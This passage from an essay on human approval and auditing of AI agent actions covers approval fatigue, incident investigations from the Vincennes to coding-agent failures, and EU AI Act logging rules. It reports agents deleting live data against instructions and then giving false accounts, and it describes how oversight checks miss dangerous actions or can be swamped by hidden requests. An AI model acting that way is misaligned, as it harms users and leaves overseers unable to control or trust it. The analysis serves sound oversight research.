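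The check is weakest at judging what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the project's history. Lena would know whether she had meant to allow that if she read the agent's request for approval.

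Attackers can find other gaps. The safety company Apollo Research built artificial attacks to test the check, which missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, only 0.09% of attempts to hijack Claude through hidden instructions succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the check. None of 720 attempts succeeded with the check on, but that result is mostly due to the models' own resistance.

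Anthropic says the check is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it gave similar advice when it made the check the default. Its experiment compared the check with typical approvers, most of whom weren't careful.

#### The case for fewer human decisions

People may make better approval decisions if firms ask them less often and about things they can judge. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the agent's plans. A plan is easier to understand than a command, and it is easy to change because the work hasn't started. The comparison suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they review them well, since they may reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different design.

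In Turan's model of a tiring reviewer, asking about everything is less safe than asking about some things. If *C* is the number of requests a reviewer can handle before tiring, the chance of catching a dangerous request after *n* reviews is:

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything at first, 60% after 45 requests, and 20% from the 65th request on. Turan applied these rates to the 125 agent actions. 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system sent all 125 to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64%.

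An attacker can exploit the same weakness by hiding one harmful request behind many harmless ones. In the simulation, a harmful request hidden behind 50 harmless actions got through 40% of the time when the system asked for approval of nearly everything, but never when it asked about only a quarter of routine actions.

Turan says that these results follow from the assumed fatigue and don't come from a study of people. Results from Anthropic's testers support the assumption that attention declines, but the testers started at about 17%, far below the model's 100%.

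Yan's experiment shows that reducing the number of requests doesn't guarantee better decisions. People who set their own rules answered about 11 requests instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action separately. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the people with their own rules saw only the kinds of action for which they had chosen "ask".

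A firm also can't safely use people's past approvals to decide where their review is needed. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that scrutiny depends on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the possible consequences. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since a person may have approved the same thing ten times because she was tired. If Lena has approved 40 invoices from one supplier, her record is a poor reason to let the agent pay the next one without asking her, especially if the account number has changed.

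Zhong and colleagues propose moving the user's decision to the end of the task. Their file system, YoloFS, holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user has seen which files it added, changed or deleted. The user can then keep or discard the changes as a group. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the user could still reject it. YoloFS asks the user before an agent gets sensitive access, because discarding changes can't undo the reading of a password.

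Payments can work similarly if the bank lets the firm prepare a batch and release it later. Lena would then see the actual list of transfers at four o'clock instead of forty separate predictions during the day. A missile strike can't be held for review this way, so the decision has to come before the launch.

In the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which sets out priorities for AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also favor decisions at defined points. They say that people cannot approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of actions. In their view, people should make the decision when an action is risky, sensitive or hard to reverse, and an agent should earn more freedom by performing reliably. They also cite evidence that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt their agents more often. An auditor who counted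 only approvals would miss these interruptions.

#### The case that responsibility requires a person

Some people would want a human decision even if the machine made fewer mistakes, because a classifier can't explain its decision to a customer or be fired or imprisoned for it. Article 36 required accountable people from the start, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires somebody who understands both the system and their own responsibility for its effects.

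Clicking "approve" without making a real decision doesn't satisfy this demand either. If a firm knows that Lena catches one bad request in seven and then blames her for the other six, her approval mainly protects the firm. She would be formally responsible for decisions that the firm had made almost impossible to get right.

Responsibility also doesn't require a separate approval for every action. Marek could decide which payments an automated check may release, set the limits and sign for the result after seeing how the check performed in tests. That would be a real decision, made with enough time and information. The law can accept such arrangements too. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to intervene, stop it and override its output, which doesn't amount to approving each step.

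This argument is less likely to persuade critics of autonomous weapons, because many of them object to a machine deciding to kill a person, however rarely it errs. Their objection would stand even if a check caught more unlawful targets than Sergeant Ruiz did. By contrast, most people care mainly that Lena's 4,800 euro payment reaches the right supplier.

Where a person must decide, an automated check can still help if it can block an action but not approve one. A payment would then go through only if Lena approved it and the check didn't block it. In Anthropic's experiment, this arrangement would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, only 6 more than the check alone. Judging by those numbers, the person would add little safety, but somebody would still have had to agree to each action, and planted tests could show whether she was reviewing the actions or just clicking.

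An auditor should therefore distinguish automated approvals from human ones. If a firm says that an automated check released 1,900 small payments and Lena approved the 26 large ones, the auditor can check that claim against the records. If the firm also says that Lena reviewed those 26 carefully, it should report how many planted requests she has seen and how many she caught. Calling all 1,926 payments "human-approved" would be false, even if the automated check did a better job than Lena.

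## Review after an incident

Suppose the forged email about the saw fooled Marek and the firm lost 240,000 euros. An auditor who asks whether a person approved the payment will find a valid signature and answer yes. Marek will want to know where the account number came from, whether the agent had also seen the real one, and why nobody called the supplier.

Routine records are useful for questions that somebody anticipated. After an incident, investigators can ask new questions, interview people, take equipment apart, and compare records that nobody normally compares. But investigators depend on evidence that somebody kept before anyone knew which parts of it would matter.

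### The tapes from the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport with both military and civilian traffic. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Seven minutes after takeoff, the cruiser's missiles hit Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard.

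Captain Will Rogers, who shot down Iran Air Flight 655, had the authority to fire, made the decision, and turned the firing key himself. An approval log would therefore have shown full human control. But the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led, found that Rogers had based his decision on false information.

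Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public that the plane was diving and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The ship's own report had also described a descending F-14. Its data tapes contradicted that report:

| | The ship's report | The data tapes |
|---|---|---|
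| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet at launch, still climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots at launch |
| Identification signal | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s | Civilian mode only |

The Navy had handled the tapes carefully. Two days after the attack, a courier took them from the ship to a naval laboratory in Virginia, which signed for them and made copies. Altitude readings from the ship's radar and the airliner's transponder both showed a steady climb. Sailors on a nearby frigate also remembered the plane climbing.

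The crew of the Vincennes may have been sincere. One man remembered the plane at 7,800 feet, which was its altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. The F-14 code probably had an ordinary explanation. An operator had selected the airliner on his console, but his identification equipment stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds and could have picked up a military plane on the ground. Two medical officers suggested that a sailor under stress, already convinced he was watching an F-14, had unconsciously made the data fit.

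The investigators could reconstruct which buttons many console operators had pressed and what data had been available to them. They couldn't do this for Rogers and two of his senior officers, because nobody could extract data from the display system they used. So the records were weakest for the people who made the decision. The large screens in front of them also couldn't show altitude in real time, so an officer had to check it on a smaller readout.

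A firm can easily end up with the same gap if it stores every message between an agent and its tools but keeps no record of what the approver's phone displayed.

Fogarty's team combined the tapes, the testimony and the logs of three ships into one timeline, in Greenwich time. The team underlined the events that came from the tapes, because it had to estimate some of the other times and couldn't be sure of their order. According to Crowe's review, the first report of falling altitude came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. A witness whose estimate was half a minute off could have placed that report after the decision it may have influenced. Investigators in an office also can't be sure of the order of events if the approval server's clock is a minute slow and the bank statement gives only the date.

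### Two Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, destroyed two friendly jets. In March, one misidentified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and both crew members died. In April, the system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its pilot died.

The crew that fired at the Tornado had about one minute to decide. The symbol on their screen indicated a missile heading straight for them, and the aircraft didn't answer an electronic identification request. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), they followed the rules for self-defense. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

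The British board had the jet's data recorder, its wreckage, and statements from witnesses in both countries. It listed eight contributory factors. Almost all of them were in place before that minute began, and a record of the crew's approval would not have shown them. The Patriot's computer used very broad criteria to identify such missiles, based on models from around the world instead of the ones Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show.

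The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, described the Patriot's operation as "largely automatic" and said that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. It also acknowledged that it often had too little data to establish the exact causes of the incidents.

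Before the board's summary came out, an Army general asked for a separate review to find out how the Army had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the problem through the system's 25-year history. Tests had shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but its developers didn't fully fix this, and operator training never covered the problem. As the automation grew, the crews' job changed from operating the system to supervising it, but their training still consisted largely of routine drills.

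Hawley warned against putting too much blame on the operators, who had in one sense done what the Army trained them to do. He could conclude this because the general had asked about the whole system. An investigator allowed to ask only whether the operators followed procedure would have found that they did and closed the Tornado case.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, during the American war with Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Estimates of the dead range from 157 to at least 175, most of them children. The Intercept (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found a "targeting error" in which the attackers used outdated coordinates and mistook the school for part of the naval base next door.

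The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Palantir's Maven targeting system, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign. It also summarizes a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that nobody saw the note and the military's systems weren't connected. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three CNN sources who said that officials had ignored repeated alerts in the targeting platform to recheck old intelligence.

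In October, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). He may well be right, but investigators would also need to know whether that person saw the alerts, how old the target data appeared to be, and who was responsible for checking it. If the school was already on an outdated list, a person choosing targets from that list without AI could have made the same mistake.

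The Pentagon probably has the answers to some of these questions. But in early July, after more than 120 days, it had published no findings, although it had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit (Associated Press, 2026). Later that month, members of Congress demanded that it release the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026). It had still not published them in late October.

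### Two incidents with coding agents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped his live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

Lemkin had let the agent work on the project, but he hadn't approved the deletion and had forbidden changes of any kind. He had given that instruction only in a conversation, and nothing in the software enforced it. He had the conversation and published parts of it. Replit had a way to restore the database. The agent told him this wouldn't work, but he tried it and got his data back.

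Nobody has publicly established why the agent ran the command. When Lemkin asked, it replied that it had "panicked". This answer is weak evidence because a language model writes its explanation afterward and may have no access to whatever produced the command. A model can produce a plausible account without remembering anything, unlike the sailors on the Vincennes, who misremembered what they had seen.

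Zhong and colleagues studied public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, and found that many of the agents' own accounts were unreliable. The agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. In another 11%, it gave false information, such as invented test results or recovery steps. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

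They also describe two ways an instruction like Lemkin's can fail. In 38 reports, the model ignored an instruction. In 28, the instruction was no longer in the text the model received, because the program had shortened a long conversation. The user may see the same chat in both cases, so an investigator needs the exact text the program sent to the model just before the command to tell whether to look for a fault in the model or in the program around it.

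Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones. Separation is a better remedy than giving the agent another instruction, because it works even if nobody finds out why the agent ignored the last one.

The second incident happened inside Amazon. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to a cloud service the previous December. Engineers had let it make changes, and it had decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. According to the newspaper's sources, nobody had required the usual approval from a second person.

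Amazon disputed this account. It called the incident "user error, not AI error" and said the incident affected only a cost-tracking tool in one region. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but that the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. The company has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Somebody gave the engineer's account too much access, and the agent chose a destructive solution with that access. It is unclear from public reports whether the engineer saw the plan to delete the environment before Kiro carried it out. If he did, he made a bad decision; otherwise, "user error" refers to a permissions mistake that somebody may have made weeks earlier. Amazon's logs may show whether he saw the plan, but outsiders have only the company's summary and the newspaper's anonymous sources.

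### Who investigates

Fogarty worked for US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of American forces in the region. This helped him get the tapes and interview the crew within days, but it also meant that the military was investigating itself. In their radio warnings, the crew had said the Vincennes was in international waters. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, later concluded that it was inside Iranian territorial waters, and Crowe eventually acknowledged this on television. An organization that investigates itself can be honest about a misread altitude and still avoid asking whether its ship should have been there.

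Publication also depends on the organization's goodwill. According to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, the military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18. With Minab, the delay has already lasted most of a year.

In civil aviation, by contrast, an accident investigation under Annex 13 of the international aviation convention aims only to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can obtain evidence from airlines and manufacturers but can't punish anyone. The law also keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. A pilot can therefore admit a mistake more freely, although prosecutors and courts can still pursue the case with their own evidence.

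AI agents have no established equivalent. To trace the forged account number, Marek has to ask the agent's maker, the model's maker, the email provider and two banks for their records, and each may have reasons to refuse. A board with the NTSB's powers could require all of them to cooperate. It couldn't examine every misdirected payment, but it could concentrate on the most serious and the most instructive cases, as aviation boards do.

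For now, lawmakers have concentrated on making companies report incidents:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What they report | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from loss of control or from a stolen or altered model; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
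| To whom | National market surveillance authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2 August 2028. Article 73 will therefore have little practical effect for another year.

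Neither law would have produced a public account of the incidents described here. The EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't include paying suppliers' invoices, and it generally doesn't include coding. California's law sets a far higher threshold, a catastrophic risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage. The reports companies file under it are exempt from public-records requests, though the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized summaries starting in 2027.

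Article 73 contains one rule that any firm could adopt today. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The natural reaction to a software failure is to fix it within the hour, which may destroy the evidence.

Courts can force companies to hand over records, but they are slow and hear only the cases that somebody brings. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a suit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Blycha and colleagues also point out that today's technical standards can establish that an agent had permission to act, but not who is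 legally responsible for it.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person in an automated system can have a similar function. When the system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

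A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 fits this description. An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause but also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, including its failure to deal with the complacency that automation encourages. Prosecutors declined to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

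In the Vincennes case, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that early leaks from the inquiry put the blame on the crew, not on the ship's Aegis combat system. Fogarty recommended no punishment, but the head of Central Command issued a letter of censure to the officer who had passed the false altitude to Rogers. Crowe disagreed, and the defense secretary had the letter withdrawn. Crowe also said that Aegis had "performed as designed", but this doesn't mean the design was good, and he recommended that the Navy improve the displays.

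The officer was still partly to blame, because the correct altitude was on a readout in front of him and he didn't look. Elish's idea can be misused to excuse anyone who works with a machine. Investigators have to establish what the person could reasonably have noticed and done, and then ask the same about the people who designed the equipment, wrote the rules and set the workload.

One person can also take the blame even when an inquiry finds wider problems. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Janes reports that Navy investigators criticized joint training and a lack of cohesion across the carrier group. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship's captain lost his command, and the Navy has declined to say what other action it took.

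An approval record can make this worse. Marek's signature covers the full account number, so the agent's maker can cite it to claim that the customer approved the payment. A stronger signature makes that claim sound more convincing. The investigation may end there if the firm kept no other records.

The same record can protect Marek if it includes the circumstances of his approval. His phone may have displayed only "Brandt Saws" and hidden the account number behind a link, or the agent may have found two different numbers and not mentioned the conflict. In either case, much of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed the screen or the agent. But if a warning about the new account filled half the screen and Marek dismissed it in two seconds, the record rightly counts against him.

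### What to preserve

Investigators can put an agent in the same situation again, which they couldn't do with Captain Rogers. They can give the same model the same text a hundred times, with its tools disconnected, and count how often it makes the same mistake. They can then add the missing account number to the approval screen and test whether people notice it. This is possible only if somebody kept the text and the screen, and the model's maker still runs that version.

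After an incident, the firm should first stop the agent from acting. Before anyone repairs or restarts it, somebody should turn off automatic deletion and save:

- the versions of the model, the program around it and the payment policy, with all settings, tools and permissions in force at the time;
- the exact text that the program sent to the model and everything the model returned, including requests that failed;
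- the approval screen as the person saw it, with any warnings and any details it hid;
- the approval itself, with the signer, the time and the precise action it covered;
- the records of the bank or other outside service, which may include actions missing from the agent's log;
- the difference between each system's clock and a common time source;
- the approver's workload that day, their training, and earlier complaints or near misses;
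- a hash of every saved file, deposited outside the firm, and a list of everyone who has handled the originals.

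## Where civilian settings make proof easier and where they make it harder

Marek has a practical reason to save those files. If a customer loses money and sues him, a court can order him to hand them over. A government accused of an autonomous strike can usually refuse to release its records. But the government knows how many armed drones it owns and when each one fired, while Marek may not know how many agents his employees use.

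### Records that a court can demand

In an American federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other, and a party that expects a lawsuit must stop deleting them. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, if a party destroys electronic records to keep them from its opponent, the judge may presume that they were unfavorable or decide the case against that party. A firm that deliberately deletes a week of logs so that an auditor has to answer "undecidable" therefore takes a legal risk. But the judge must find that the firm meant to deprive its opponent of the records, so losing them by accident while moving servers isn't enough.

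Courts have already used these powers on AI companies. In May 2025, the judge handling the New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The duty to save new conversations ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

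Armed forces can often keep their records out of court. In 1948 a US Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians aboard sued. The government refused to produce the accident report, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures but gave no details of the secret equipment. A foreign government would have had even less chance of seeing the report than the widows, who were suing their own government.

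The power to compel records is probably the largest advantage of civilian settings, but using it is slow, and somebody has to sue or open an investigation first. A court also can't order Marek to produce a screenshot of an approval screen if nobody saved one.

### The other side of the transaction

When Lena pays for timber, the supplier knows whether the money arrived and will complain if it didn't. EU rules against money laundering require each bank to keep its own records for five years after the customer relationship ends. The supplier wants to be paid and Marek doesn't want to pay twice, so they are unlikely to agree on a false story.

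For an outside record to support a claim that the agent's log is complete, Zhao and colleagues require that it be independent and that no relevant action can bypass it. A bank's record meets this test for transfers from one account, and a mail gateway's record does if the firm has no other way to send email. But if Marek's agent deletes a folder on the firm's own server, there may be no outside record of it.

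A missile also has a recipient, but the people it hits see only the explosion. They may be able to prove where and when it landed, but not whether Major Dahl decided to fire it. Because they are on the other side of a war, they may also have reasons to accuse him falsely.

### Connection, time and ordinary secrets

An agent that runs on a company's servers needs a connection to act, and the company can shut it down at any time. A drone, by contrast, may be able to attack after losing its radio link.

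Most office decisions can also wait. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, but Marek can take 20 minutes to call Brandt Saws. But in August 2012 Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after installing faulty trading software. A person couldn't have approved each order, so the useful human decisions were about the limits and the off switch, as they are for missile defenses.

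Faster payments make it more important that approval comes before the money is sent. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to let customers send transfers that arrive within ten seconds. Marek can take as long as he likes to approve a transfer, but he will have almost no time to call it back afterwards.

Civilian approval records are easier to show to an auditor because the secrets in them are mostly ordinary. A business may not want competitors to see what it pays for timber, but it can show an accountant who has signed a confidentiality agreement. A government can't rely on such an agreement if the inspector may report to an enemy. Many firms also handle enough approvals for an auditor to sample them and hide tests among them, which is difficult with a few hundred military strikes a year.

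### Recognizing a consequential action

The glass box on Ruiz's drone only has to detect missile launches, which are loud, hot and always consequential. An office has no comparable signal that an agent has just done something important.

In 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy didn't allow. As Blycha and colleagues note, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars. The chatbot had moved no money and changed no files, so a rule requiring approval for payments and deletions wouldn't have applied to its answer.

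The variety of actions also makes sampling less informative. Suppose an agent performs 60 kinds of action and an auditor spreads 3,000 random checks evenly among them, which gives 50 checks per kind. Even if she finds no unapproved actions, she can say only that the unapproved share of each kind is probably below about 6%, compared with 0.1% if she had checked 3,000 similar payments.

A missile launch is easy to identify as an act that needs human approval. A firm can partly reproduce this for payments by sending them all through one gateway and requiring approval above a fixed amount. This works much less well for email, because an email gateway carries both harmless replies and promises that bind the firm, and a person or program has to read the messages to tell them apart.

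### Operators that nobody has counted

Around 40 countries own armed drones, few enough for a treaty body to contact them all, but millions of businesses and individuals could run an AI agent. Blycha and colleagues believe that people in most organizations now use agents without official approval, often without the directors' knowledge. If Lena has connected a free AI agent to her work mailbox, Marek's personal attestation that he has listed every agent will be false, even though he made it sincerely.

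No single company could supply the missing list. Bengio and colleagues describe responsibility for agents as spread across developers, the firms that use the agents, cloud providers and open-source projects. They estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it, and its maker has no log of what it does.

Methods designed for arms control won't find an AI agent running on a single office computer. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. But the agent needs a bank to move money, whereas a state that hides a small autonomous drone can fire it without anyone else's service. An auditor therefore has a better chance of finding the agent through the services it uses than by searching for the computer.

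Firms also have a commercial reason to ask for approval less often. Each request takes an employee's time, and a software company may lose customers if its agent interrupts people more than a rival's does. But armies are under at least as much pressure to avoid delays, because a drone that waits for an order may be shot down. The need for speed makes proof harder in both settings.

### Approvers who can refuse to be filmed

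An army decides who may sit at Ruiz's console, trains him and can order him to repeat a test. He may face a court-martial if he lies in an official statement. Lena may have learned to approve payments by reading a pop-up window. Marek can send her on a course, but nobody has the authority to send him on one, or to send a person who uses an agent to book a family holiday.

The sealed-record proposal for drones includes video of the operator's hands. Filming Lena's hands all day would be hard to justify under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An employer needs a legal basis for collecting personal data, may collect only what is necessary for a stated purpose, and may not keep it longer than that purpose requires. Marek usually can't rely on Lena's consent either, because an employee who fears for her job isn't free to refuse.

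Two judgments of the European Court of Human Rights show roughly where the limits on workplace monitoring are. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private messages on a work account and then fired him. The court found a violation of his right to privacy, partly because the Romanian judges hadn't established whether the employer had told him in advance about the extent of the monitoring. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), the court found no violation where a supermarket had noticed large losses, used hidden cameras for ten days, and caught cashiers stealing.

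Planted tests are easier to defend than secret filming if Marek tells Lena that they will happen, though not when. He should also explain what he measures and who sees the results. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs the council's agreement before introducing technical systems that can monitor employees' behavior or performance.

Privacy law can also conflict with a hash chain, because someone may be entitled to have personal data erased, and deleting an entry breaks the chain. Kodathala's solution is to encrypt the contents of each entry. To erase someone's data, the gateway clears the encrypted contents but keeps the row, so the chain can still be verified. This works if the chain depends on a hash of the contents, not on the contents directly. If the firm added a random number to a short entry before hashing it, it must delete that number too. An auditor can then still see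 that the entry existed and when the gateway wrote it, but can't read it.

The GDPR lets a firm refuse to erase data that it needs for a legal claim or is legally required to keep, so privacy law is unlikely to prevent Marek from keeping Lena's signed approval of a large payment. But privacy law does make it harder to gather evidence that she was paying attention, which was already the weakest part of the file.

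### What the EU AI Act requires

Civilian law does contain some duties to keep logs and provide human oversight. The most detailed are in the EU's AI Act, where they apply to "high-risk" systems:

- **Article 12** requires that the system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes, and monitor how the system operates.
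- **Article 14** requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, says otherwise.
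- **Article 26** requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to follow the instructions and monitor the system. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also keep the logs under its own control for at least six months, with the same exception, and employers must inform affected workers before they start using such a system at work.

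A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by their face. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorized people have separately verified and confirmed it. The log must identify them. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as the face scan that unlocks a phone.

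This rule resembles the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, but the log doesn't have to show what either person looked at or for how long.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the duties in Articles 12 and 14 of the Act apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I. The 2026 amendment that set these dates postponed Articles 19 and 26 in the same way.

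The Act has no separate category for agents. An agent is high-risk if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness, or deciding who gets public benefits. There are exceptions for narrow supporting tasks. An agent can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by Annex I, such as a medical device or a lift, and that product needs an outside safety assessment. Lena's payment agent meets neither condition, but it could become high-risk if Marek used it to rank job applicants. He could then take on the provider's duties because he had changed its purpose.

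Annex III also lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers. An AI system that scored how well Lena reviewed payments could therefore be high-risk, even though the agent making the payments is not.

For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own compliance, much as states would under the Geneva draft. The important difference is that the authorities can request the logs and impose fines. Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. A firm could log every action and still have no independent record and no grant. Six months is also a short time to keep logs. Altmann expected a treaty body to wait months, perhaps a little more than a year, before opening a sealed recording. A customer may discover a fraud even later.

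The EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so it does not require a member state's army to log who approved a strike.

### Who plays the treaty inspector?

No one person is responsible for checking whether Lena reads the payments she approves. Her bank keeps the independent record, the accountant who audits the firm's books can sample it, and a large customer can demand a contractual right to inspect the approvals. A regulator may step in if something goes badly wrong. Each of them can easily assume that somebody else has done the checking.

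The closest civilian equivalents to resident inspectors work inside AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

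METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can't veto them, as *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports. However, it can require redactions, which it describes as narrow. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. It considers an evaluator independent only if, among other things, the evaluator holds no equity in the company.

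METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, was the first large test of these terms. It assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but it reported that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

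A British parliamentary committee then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the missing information or the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Civilian secrets can evidently be as hard to inspect as military ones when they are valuable enough. METR could at least deposit a hash of the unredacted report with a third party, so that the full text could be checked against it if it is ever released.

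The arrangement still allowed METR to disagree in public. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

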